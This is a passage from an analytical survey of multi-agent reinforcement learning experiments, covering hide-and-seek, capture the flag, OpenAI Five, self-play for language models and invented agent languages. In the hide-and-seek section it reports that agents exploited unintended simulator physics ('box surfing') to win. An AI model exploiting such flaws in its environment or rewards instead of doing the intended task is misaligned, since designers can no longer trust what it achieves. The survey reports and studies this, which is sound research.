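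The comparison also favoured the wrestler, because sumo had trained it to stand its ground, while the walker had learned to keep moving forward and was walking when the gusts hit. A humanoid trained alone to stand still against random pushes would have been a better control. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the wrestler's balance came from having an opponent and how much from practising a more relevant task.

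The experiment with the permanent exploration reward doesn't settle this either, because those agents were competing too. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compare training with and without a rival, using small racing drones. One reward scheme gave 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the rival and 50 for completing a lap first, and deducted points for sharp turns and crashes. Under this scheme, one drone trained against a rival that was also learning, and another trained alone. Two more drones, one with a rival and one without, received a reward for every bit of progress towards the next gate.

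Neither drone that had trained alone completed a three-lap run on the harder of two tracks, with obstacles in the way. The reward for progress made the task harder because it penalised any detour around an obstacle. The drone trained by competition with the simpler reward won 91% of its simulated races on average. It also flew more cautiously once its opponent had crashed, cutting its average speed from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second. In one real race, the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

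This is better evidence for the 2017 claim than the 2017 experiments provided, because two of the drones differed only in whether they trained against a competitor. Competition mattered less on easy tracks. On the simpler track without obstacles, the competitive drone won only 62% of its races against the drone that had trained alone with the same rewards. Pasumarti and colleagues describe the aim as simply winning, but their drones are rewarded for every gate they pass, even when they are behind. The competitive drone also had limited robustness. It crashed in all three real races against a drone trained differently, twice while clearly ahead.

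Researchers who train humanoids to box still help them learn basic skills. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the reward is 30 points for winning or −30 for losing, plus shaping terms. In *RoboStriker* (2026), the agents first learn various movements, then compete by choosing among them.

### Hide-and-seek

In March 2019, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind named the general idea in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. An autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that arises because agents keep adapting to each other. The researchers imagine a person alone at a Go board, placing stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing more to learn. Adding a second player who wants the same territory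 turns the task into Go, where each player has to adapt to the other.

Six months later, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) reported OpenAI's best-known example in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated world with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 40%, no agent receives a reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider receives 1 per step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. The only other reward term is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area.

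The agents learned by PPO and self-play and went through six stages.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
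| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

The reward has no term for boxes or ramps, so the tool use is emergent in the strict sense. It is a clearer example of emergence than the wrestling because the agents needed no exploration reward. They were spheres that could push themselves in any direction, so they did not have to learn to stand before they could chase and flee.

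The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so a box it stands on and holds moves with it. The designers had unknowingly made this possible in the simulation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies, and Baker and colleagues list surfing among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the design.

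Larger teams of hiders locked more boxes during the preparation phase, but far less than in proportion to their size. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This may be partly because some games had only a few boxes.

How far the agents got depended on the environment. With walls in random places, all six stages appeared even when each team had a single agent and the number and shapes of the boxes never changed. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages. When each team had only one agent, they reached two, and some hiders ran away behind boxes they used as movable shields. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one lock per team, greatly increased the training needed.

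The training method mattered just as much. Each agent had a centralised critic, a network used only in training, which received information about the whole world, including what the walls hid from the agents. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what the agents could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps. The standard version reached the fourth stage after 132 million episodes and 34 hours, but versions with an eighth or a quarter of its batch size never reached it. According to *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), slight changes in rewards or settings can alter results in this kind of research, and researchers often document too little for others to reproduce their results exactly.

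New rules led to strategies the designers had not planned. In one variant, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. While the seekers still couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### Did the agents learn to build?

Baker and colleagues tested whether hide-and-seek had taught agents general skills by training them further on each of five related tasks. If it had, the agents should learn these tasks faster than beginners. The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with new agents and with agents that had explored alone, rewarded for reaching rarely visited situations.

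The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the solitary explorers and new agents at locking a box and returning to the start, at locking boxes in a hidden order, and at placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the solitary explorers at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall. On the task closest to their own game, building a shelter around a cylinder, they eventually did as well as new agents but took slightly longer to learn. Agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the box-arranging tasks as agents from later stages.

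These results are evidence that the agents had not learned what a shelter is. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were so entangled with the rest of the policy that further training could not easily separate them. The agents could build very well in situations where building had helped them hide, but that experience did little to help them build elsewhere.

Seven years later, *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to the game with agents that knew about ramps and shelters from the start. The hider and the seeker each used a pretrained AI model. They took turns, saw the world through generated images, and acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each agent wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders built a shelter from panels by the fourth round, and a seeker used a ramp to climb over a wall by the tenth.

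The abstract contrasts the four rounds with the millions of episodes that conventional learning needed. According to the main text, however, the numbers should not be treated as an efficiency ratio, because the 2019 agents started with random networks while the new ones already had general knowledge of tools. For the new agents, the difficulty was getting a body to carry out a familiar idea. In one game, a seeker's jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The demonstration provides little evidence about whether competition can produce the idea of using a ramp.

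### When progress stops

In their paper on autocurricula, Leibo and colleagues caution that competition may not keep producing new strategies. Agents may cycle through the same strategies, or forget how to beat earlier opponents, so that old tricks work again. In a game with few possible strategies, they are likely to reach an equilibrium and stop changing. Go and chess seem to keep producing new ideas because they allow an enormous number of strategies.

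Training against a large and varied set of past opponents helps prevent forgetting, as it did in sumo, but it cannot add strategies that a game doesn't have. Hide-and-seek probably has few, as Baker and colleagues expect no stages beyond the six already seen in the environment as built. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that competition alone will generate enough variety. They suggest that people escaped the cycles because human culture preserves earlier discoveries, and they leave open how to achieve something similar with artificial agents.

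Progress can also stop when one side wins too easily. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a boxer that hits much harder than its opponent and learns to knock it out at once. The weaker boxer never has a chance to learn footwork, and the stronger one has no reason to learn anything else.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to change the learning rule for one agent, the leader, so that its policy updates account for the other agent's best response. LOLA uses a similar idea but anticipates only one of the other agent's learning steps. They tested the rule on two agents that each balance a pole on a cart, with a spring joining the carts. An agent with 30% of its rival's strength did much worse than its rival under ordinary training but matched it when trained as the leader.

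In a fencing game between simulated robots, many of the 70 attackers that Yang and colleagues trained settled on cautious play, because every attack risks a penalty. The two best attackers had trained as leaders. They lured the defender into an awkward arm position and struck as it tried to get out. One of the settings that produced them also produced an aggressive attacker that did badly, so the outcome still depended on the random seed.

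### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, several teams have also adapted self-play to language models by having a model write problems for itself to solve. The motive, according to *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), is that language models learn from prompts that come mostly from people, which limits the number and difficulty of the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes tasks and solves them, and an external environment checks the tasks and the answers. The rewards favour tasks that are difficult for the solver but not beyond it, so the proposer has the same function as a well-matched opponent.

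In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, smaller models often stopped improving within a few iterations, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an unrestricted proposer ends up with a narrow, repetitive set of problems of declining quality. Restricting the words it could use kept the problems varied but did not stop the decline in quality, because the system measures difficulty by how much the solver's answers differ, and they differ on badly posed problems as well as hard ones.

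The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study in which self-play collapsed unless the researchers controlled what entered the training data and tied the reward to something outside the model. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by giving the model a third role, as a guide, in addition to proposing and solving problems. The guide scores each proposed problem by how clean and natural it is, and by its relevance to target problems that the solver has not yet solved. The researchers tested this method on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

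## Matches against human players

The wrestling and hide-and-seek agents competed only against other agents, so their win rates don't measure their skill by any outside standard. In 2018, DeepMind and OpenAI each tested agents against people in team video games. A team can win such a game by cooperating well, but also by reacting faster or aiming better, so a win is evidence of cooperation only to the extent that we can rule out those other advantages.

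### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained DeepMind agents on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores a capture by picking up the opponents' flag and carrying it to their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

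Each agent saw an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own position, 15 times per second, and chose among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. It also received the points that the game awards for events such as picking up a flag. The maps varied from game to game, so memorising one layout did not help. Agents trained in teams of two. Teammates learned separately and could not send each other messages.

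Agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing. The discount factor probably contributed to this. At 0.99 per step, the reward for a win is discounted to about 0.22 of its value ten seconds before the end of the game and about 0.0001 a minute before it, so early actions get almost no credit for the result. Agents in a second baseline, rewarded with Quake's own points, did learn, but they stopped improving before they were as good as strong human players.

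### Rewards that evolve

Jaderberg and colleagues let each agent have its own reward instead of fixing one by hand. The game distinguishes 13 events, and every agent had a table that assigned an internal reward to each event. The table below compares the rewards for one attack under Quake's points and under two agents' tables, whose values are invented.

| Event | Quake's points | Agent A | Agent B |
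|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| An opponent tags the agent, which drops the flag | 0 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Its teammate picks up the flag | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Its teammate captures the flag | 5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The two agents' total rewards are similar, but they will learn different behavior. Agent A gets most of its reward when the team scores. Agent B gets most of its reward for grabbing the flag, so it has little incentive to get the flag home.

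Learning took place on two levels in a population of 30 agents. On the inner level, each agent used reinforcement learning to increase its own internal reward. On the outer level, a program compared agents by their estimated chance of winning. It copied the stronger agent's network, reward table and learning settings to the weaker one, and occasionally raised or lowered one of the copied values by 20%. The reward tables of agents that won more often would therefore spread. This method is called population-based training.

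Teammates and opponents came from the same population, whereas Bansal and colleagues had used older versions of one rival as opponents. The program favoured players of similar skill. An agent was about 1.6 times as likely to be matched with an equally strong player as with one it would beat two times in three, and about 90 times as likely as with one it would always beat.

Early in training, the agents' reward tables assigned a high value to picking up the opponents' flag. That value later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team both doubled.

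Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Capture the Flag*, a post on DeepMind's website, that the agents learned everything "from a single reinforcement signal per match", which was whether their team had won. This is true only of the outer level. The inner level needed the 13 events, and the researchers had decided in advance which were good and which were bad. A change of 20% cannot make a positive number negative, so evolution could adjust the strength of these preferences but never reverse them. Three of the rewarded events were a teammate capturing, picking up or returning a flag, so the agents had a direct interest in their partner's success from the beginning.

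### The tournament

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in a tournament on maps that neither they nor the agents had seen before. The organisers mixed people and agents at random in teams of two, did not tell the players who was who, and did not let them talk. On average, two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time.

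Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. They could talk to each other and played repeatedly against one pair of agents that had stopped learning. After six hours on a single complex map, they were winning consistently. They had mapped the agents' usual routes and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed with every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

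The agents would have produced the same tournament result even if they cooperated no better with each other than with a stranger. Jaderberg and colleagues rated players with a version of the Elo system that treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings. In such a system, if replacing one agent with a person reduces a team's odds of beating two agents to 1 to 19 (a 5% chance), then replacing both should reduce them to 1 to 361 (about 0.3%). Two people would therefore almost never beat two agents, which is what happened.

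The human pairs were strangers who could not talk, so they set a low standard for cooperation. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but people may simply prefer a teammate who captures a lot of flags.

In a better test of cooperation, two copies of the same agent played without opponents and were scored on how many flags they captured. Pairs trained by ordinary self-play with Quake's points as rewards captured 9 per match. Pairs from a population trained with the same rewards captured 14, and with evolved rewards they captured 23. The full agent scored 37. One part of its network updated at every step and another only every few steps, which helped it to remember and to carry out longer plans. Jaderberg and colleagues treat this score as a measure of how well agents cooperate while navigating. But an agent that navigates better on its own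 would also raise the score, and they report no single-agent results that would separate the two effects.

The agents may also have learned to cooperate only in small groups. According to techyes' news report *Deepmind ai agent video game quake iii capture the flag*, larger teams of agents did worse, and a team of four had a 65% chance of winning. The report concludes that their cooperation may not scale to more complex teams. But the agents had trained only in pairs, and might have done better if they had trained in fours.

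### Reactions and aim

The agents were faster and more accurate than people at tagging opponents. They attempted a tag an average of 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48%. People, who had a sharper picture and finer controls, made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

To see how much aim mattered, the researchers made some of the agents' successful tags fail in matches against Quake's scripted bots. As the agents' accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, their win rate fell from 100% to 90%. At human accuracy, they still beat the bots more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Aim therefore seems to account for a good part of their margin over the bots, but the test may underestimate the agents because they had no chance to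 adapt to the handicap.

In 2019, the team trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of games against them, intermediate players 12% and the testers 30%. These agents made about as many tags as people but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This is the most convincing fairness check, because the agents had learned with the delay and no longer tagged more often than their opponents. Their remaining advantage could come from navigation, timing or teamwork.

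### Camping and following

DeepMind based its claim of "complex cooperative agents" partly on what the agents did between captures. Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second pieces and described every step by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the teammate was in the same room and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each piece into a short list of numbers, and a clustering program sorted the pieces into 32 groups. The researchers interpreted one group as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which human players call camping, another as following a teammate, and a third as defending the agent's own base.

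No event in the reward tables rewards camping, following or base defence, so these behaviours are emergent in the strict sense. Camping appeared early in training. Following became common midway and then almost disappeared, while base defence increased towards the end, as the internal penalty for opposing captures rose. DeepMind attributes the decline in following to teammates having learned to divide the work. That is plausible, since two players in the same place cannot attack and defend at once, but nobody tested it, for instance by making trained agents follow each other and counting the flags they captured.

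The clustering method found behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance, which makes it much better evidence than the selected videos of wrestlers, though it can detect only patterns that the 56 facts describe. The results also qualify the description of the agents as humanlike. The agents' play most resembled people's after 200,000 of the 450,000 training games, roughly when they overtook strong human players, and became less similar after that.

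### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 requires much longer plans. Two teams of five players compete to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one "hero". Computer-controlled soldiers march along three paths between the bases. Players who kill them earn gold and experience, which make their heroes stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions per hero. OpenAI had beaten professionals at the one-against-one version in 2017, and it named its system for the full team game OpenAI Five.

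*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes the final version, which learned by PPO and played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. According to OpenAI, it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 by April 2019, in ten months of real time. When OpenAI introduced the system, it said it had expected such long games to require fundamentally new methods (OpenAI, 2018), but existing ones turned out to be enough at this scale.

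The reward was hand-made. Members of the team wrote it at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. These are some of its terms:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
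| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero that gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, to offset part of the gold and experience | The hero that makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in a game that rewards from that stage would otherwise dominate learning. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss.

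### Team spirit

Five heroes with individual rewards may compete for the same gold. OpenAI therefore mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average, using a weight called team spirit, τ. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero receives:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero dies holding off an enemy, and this lets a teammate make a kill worth 300 gold and 200 experience. Ignoring the other reward terms, the killer gets 1.8 for the gold and 0.4 for the experience, minus 0.6 for the kill itself, for a total of 1.6. The dead hero gets −1 and the other three get nothing, so the team's average reward is 0.12.

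| Team spirit | Killer | Hero that died | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | −0.66 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The sacrifice helps the team, but it increases the dying hero's own reward only if τ is above about 0.89. OpenAI raised τ gradually, from 0.3 to 1 in the final system. Sharing all rewards from the beginning would make learning noisier, because each hero would be rewarded for things it didn't influence.

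In a 2018 post, OpenAI stated that team spirit controls teamwork, but the experiment that Berner and colleagues report measured how fast the system gained skill, not how well the heroes worked together. A team spirit of 0 was best at the very start of training, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later but did not test this. Once the software was finished, they trained a second system from scratch. It beat the original in more than 98% of games although its team spirit had reached only 0.8, so complete sharing was evidently not necessary for play at that level.

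In a different experiment, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for winning or losing, and lengthened the period over which the agent valued future rewards from three minutes to an hour. The system learned much more slowly but still came to beat a scripted opponent consistently. The researchers watched its games and judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The heroes still shared the reward for winning, but they received none for the steps towards it. This is the best evidence that coordinated fighting in Dota 2 can emerge without direct rewards, though it rests on the researchers' impressions. It also suggests that the flag-carrying agents might have learned something from wins alone if they had valued the future more, though the two games differ in many other ways.

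At one stage of development, all five of OpenAI's heroes tended to walk down a single lane together and fight whatever they met, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random in training and penalising them for leaving. In a later test, this made little difference.

### Wins, losses and restrictions

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
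|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, one game each | 0 | 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | The public, in 3,193 teams | 7,215 | 42 |

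OpenAI Five lost only one game on 5 August 2018, in which the audience had picked heroes for it that worked badly together. The system's own estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% before play began (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI attributed the later victories over the team OG mainly to training with eight times as much computation as at The International that August.

The system's 99.4% win rate in the public trial includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had properly started. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. All of its losses were to 29 teams.

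The main criticism at the time was that the bots played a restricted version of Dota 2. In June 2018, both sides had to use the same five heroes, and several important features were missing. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) pointed out that having so few heroes made the game much simpler. After OpenAI lifted many restrictions, The Register (2018) still objected that the match against paiN Gaming did not capture the game's full complexity. Even the version that beat OG supported only 17 of 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts decided what the heroes bought, which abilities they improved and how they used the courier, the unit that delivers their purchases.

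Until August 2018, the matches used a modified rule that gave every hero its own invulnerable courier, instead of one vulnerable courier per team. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the system's signature style of constant pressure to these couriers, which kept bringing healing items so that the heroes could attack without a break. Many observers felt that the couriers made the games unlike real Dota 2. The system trained with the normal rule for only six days before it lost to the professionals, but OpenAI did not think that the short training caused the defeats.

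Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams that can run in enough parallel simulations. In an early-training experiment, expanding the pool from 17 heroes to 80 slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25, play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. The system therefore beat the world champions at a large part of Dota 2, and how much harder the rest would have been is unknown.

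### Five players or one?

In June 2018, OpenAI Five reacted within about 80 milliseconds, faster than any person. OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds for the August matches, and the final system averaged 217, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests. OpenAI said the slower reactions had not visibly changed how the system played, because its strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. OpenAI published no controlled comparison to support this.

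The program differed from human players in how it got information as well as in reaction time. It received the position and health of every visible unit as exact numbers at every step, while a person has to look around the map and click to find some of them. Berner and colleagues were impressed by how precisely the program judged when a badly injured hero could still risk an attack, which exact numbers must make easier. They do not believe the difference in information seriously biases the comparison with people, but they did not test this by limiting what the program could see.

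The five heroes had another advantage that no human team can have, because they all ran copies of the same network, with the same weights, and received almost identical observations. According to OpenAI's 2018 post, the networks had no explicit communication channel, but the final design pooled part of what each copy had processed across all five before they chose their actions. Human players have to guess what their four teammates have seen and intend to do, whereas each copy of OpenAI Five had partners that would respond to a situation just as it would. Beating OG, a practised team whose members could talk to each other, is a much harder test than beating silent strangers at capture the flag. But the win shows that five copies of one policy can coordinate, which is an easier problem than cooperation between players who have learned separately.

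The commentator Blitz, who had played against an early version of OpenAI Five, said it felt like "five selfless players". The reward function directly encouraged this selflessness, because with team spirit near 1, a hero gained nothing from an advantage that left the team's average unchanged. OpenAI Five also learned tactics that were not directly rewarded. For example, it learned without copying human games to give up its safer lane and take over the opponents' safer lane, a tactic that had become standard among professionals only a few years earlier. There was no specific reward for that exchange, although there were rewards for the gold and towers it could bring.

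At the April 2019 event, OpenAI gave the system a harder test of cooperation by replacing some of the copies with people, although it had trained only with itself. Testers said they felt supported, and the commentator Sheever recalled that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". OpenAI found it encouraging that a competitive system could become a cooperative one so easily. It did not report how often mixed teams won compared with teams of five people or five copies, so we cannot tell whether the agents adapted to their human partners or just played well beside them. Later experiments with the cooking game Overcooked measured that difference directly.

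## Demonstrations of invented languages

Teammates in capture the flag had to coordinate without sending each other messages. Other experiments of 2017 and 2018 let agents send symbols that meant nothing at the start of training, to see whether they would develop a shared code. In theory, a shared reward should lead to a working code, but not necessarily to a compositional one, built from reusable parts. OpenAI nevertheless reported a compositional code in March 2017 and was unusually open about the design choices behind it.

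### Sending partners to landmarks

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) describes small groups of agents on a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal consisting of an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a place, and the agent that should carry it out. The red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark. The blue agent cannot see that goal, so the red agent has to communicate it.

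At every time step, each agent can move, turn its gaze and send one of 20 symbols to all the others. The agents share one reward, the sum of their individual rewards, and all run the same policy network, which has a memory for the symbols it receives.

Mordatch and Abbeel wrote the whole simulation, including collisions, as smooth equations. This let a program calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the total reward, whereas the trial-and-error methods in the other experiments estimate this from noisy samples. The program did this calculation for 1,024 new random worlds at every training step.

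Symbols are an obstacle to this calculation, because nothing lies halfway between one symbol and another. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax gets around the problem by letting agents send blends during training. If the network gives symbol k the probability pₖ, the program adds random noise εₖ to log pₖ and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

shareₖ = exp(log pₖ + εₖ) / Σⱼ exp(log pⱼ + εⱼ)

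Suppose three symbols have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random noise for each is 0.2, 1.4 and 0. The listener then receives a blend of 36% of the first symbol, 59% of the second and 5% of the third. The noise keeps the choice of symbol random, while the shares change smoothly with the weights, so the program can trace a listener's mistake back to the speaker and calculate how the message should have differed. After training, the agents send one whole symbol at a time.

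This makes inventing a code much easier than it would be for independent learners. A speaker that learns by trial and error finds out only whether the listener succeeded. Running the same network in every agent also helps, because the speaker and the listener then use the same policy in different roles.

### The code and its substitutes

In tests of the physical task, agents earned an average reward of −0.392 with communication and −0.920 without it. Agents that could not communicate headed for the middle of all the landmarks, which was the best they could do.

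Pairs of agents developed a separate symbol for each action and each landmark colour. An agent might send the symbol for "go to" and then the one for "green". In larger groups, the agents also developed symbols for one another, distinct from those for landmarks of the same colour. With three agents, three actions and three landmarks, nine such symbols are enough for up to 27 instructions. When a world had only one landmark or one possible action, the agents developed no symbol for it because the listener did not need one.

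Mordatch and Abbeel found no fixed word order, but the symbol for the action usually came first. A listener that received "go to" could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before the message specified which one. The agents also handled some situations that had not occurred in training. They never approached landmarks of unfamiliar colours, and an agent that received two conflicting requests went to a point between the two places.

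The researchers then switched off the symbols and let the agents see each other. An agent could now point by gazing at the landmark where its partner should go. When partners could not see gazes either, the agent went to the landmark itself and the partner followed. When the partner could neither see nor hear the agent, the agent pushed it to the goal. No term in the reward function specifically rewarded leading or pushing, so these behaviours are emergent in the strict sense. However, Mordatch and Abbeel give only a few illustrated examples and do not say how often the behaviours occurred.

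### How OpenAI steered the code

*Learning to communicate* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, attributes the agents' shared language to "careful experiment design". The researchers changed the set-up because earlier versions had often produced codes they did not want.

| Unwanted code | Change to the set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol with pauses in between, like Morse code | A small cost for every utterance and a preference for finishing quickly | A larger vocabulary |
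| A single symbol for a whole instruction | A reward for using symbols that are already frequent | Separate symbols for the parts of an instruction |
| Symbols for positions, such as "top-most" | A different frame of reference for each agent | Symbols for the landmarks' colours |

The reward for frequent symbols gives each utterance of symbol k a score of log p(k), where

p(k) = n(k) / (α + n − 1)

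Here n(k) is the number of times the agents have used the symbol, n is the total number of utterances, and α is a constant. Among 100 utterances with α at 1, a symbol used 60 times scores log 0.6 = −0.51 and one used 5 times scores log 0.05 = −3.00, so an agent that replaces the rare symbol with the common one gains about 2.5. The reward discourages synonyms and favours a small vocabulary. Mordatch and Abbeel had also tried allowing fewer than 20 symbols, but training got stuck with codes that confused different concepts. With the reward, agents could try many symbols early on and drop the unnecessary ones later.

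Mordatch and Abbeel write that they found composition, in part, "to emerge when we explicitly encourage active vocabulary sizes to be small". They also credit the variety of the tasks. In a world with one possible action, an agent needs to communicate only the colour. Training on such simple worlds alongside complex ones produced symbols for single concepts, which the agents could reuse in longer messages.

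In more complex worlds, Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded the agents for accurately predicting each other's goals from their symbols. This directly rewarded messages that revealed the speaker's goal, so informative speech was not strictly emergent in the experiments that used this reward. The agents also had to use symbols in the language experiments because they could not see each other.

The designers did not choose which symbol would mean "blue" or decide that the action would usually come first. But they had seen several other codes develop and had changed the experiment until a compositional one appeared, so the result is poor evidence that cooperation alone tends to produce such a code. It is still good evidence that one can develop without examples of human language. OpenAI's before-and-after account also doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes, which would take a controlled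 comparison.

### Describing objects to a partner

Neural networks had already learned to communicate in several 2016 experiments. Foerster, who later worked on LOLA, and his colleagues trained agents to solve riddles by exchanging one-bit messages. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus let agents send each other continuous values instead of symbols. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni used a referential game, a relative of Lewis's signalling game. A sender and a receiver saw the same two images, but only the sender was told which one was the target, and it sent a symbol to help the receiver pick it. The networks learned to do this, and the researchers looked for ways to make the symbols' meanings closer to everyday categories.

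In April 2018, DeepMind used the referential game in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018). The speaker and the listener had separate networks, which learned by a policy-gradient method. Both agents received a reward of 1 when the listener picked the right object. They received no reward for a small vocabulary or accurate predictions, which makes this a cleaner test than OpenAI's.

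In one set of experiments, the agents received each object as a list of attributes, such as "has a tail" or "is black". The 463 objects were everyday things, including animals, vehicles and furniture, and the researchers kept 100 of them out of training. The listener chose among five objects, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Messages could use up to 100 different symbols.

| Longest message allowed | Different messages used | Success with familiar objects | Success with new objects | Correlation between similar objects and similar messages |
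|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 31 | 92.0% | 74.2% | 0.13 |
| 5 symbols | 293 | 98.2% | 76.8% | 0.16 |
| 10 symbols | 355 | 98.5% | 81.6% | 0.26 |

When messages were limited to two symbols, each one stood for about eleven objects. The agents still succeeded 92% of the time because the other four objects were usually very different from the target. Longer messages removed most of the ambiguity.

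The last column is a rough measure of composition. It would be 1 if more similar objects always had more similar messages, and around 0 if the messages were arbitrary. All the values are positive but low. Some messages had recognisable parts, since those for 32% of the mammals began with the same two symbols. The speaker also described new objects with messages it had never used, and the listener often understood them. But success fell to at most 42.6% for invented objects with random attributes, such as a square, red, furry, metallic thing.

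Lazaridou and colleagues also examined messages from untrained networks. These messages were useless for communication, but similar objects still tended to get similar messages, because neural networks usually turn similar inputs into similar outputs. Some of the structure therefore came from the attribute lists and the networks rather than from the agents' need to communicate.

### From attributes to images

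In the other experiments, the agents saw only images of a single coloured shape on a floor, and they had to learn to see and communicate at the same time. The researchers ran four versions of the game.

| Version | Objects to choose from | Different messages | Success with new images | What the messages described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,068 | 93.6% | Mainly the object's position |
| B | 2 | 13 | 93.4% | No clear attribute |
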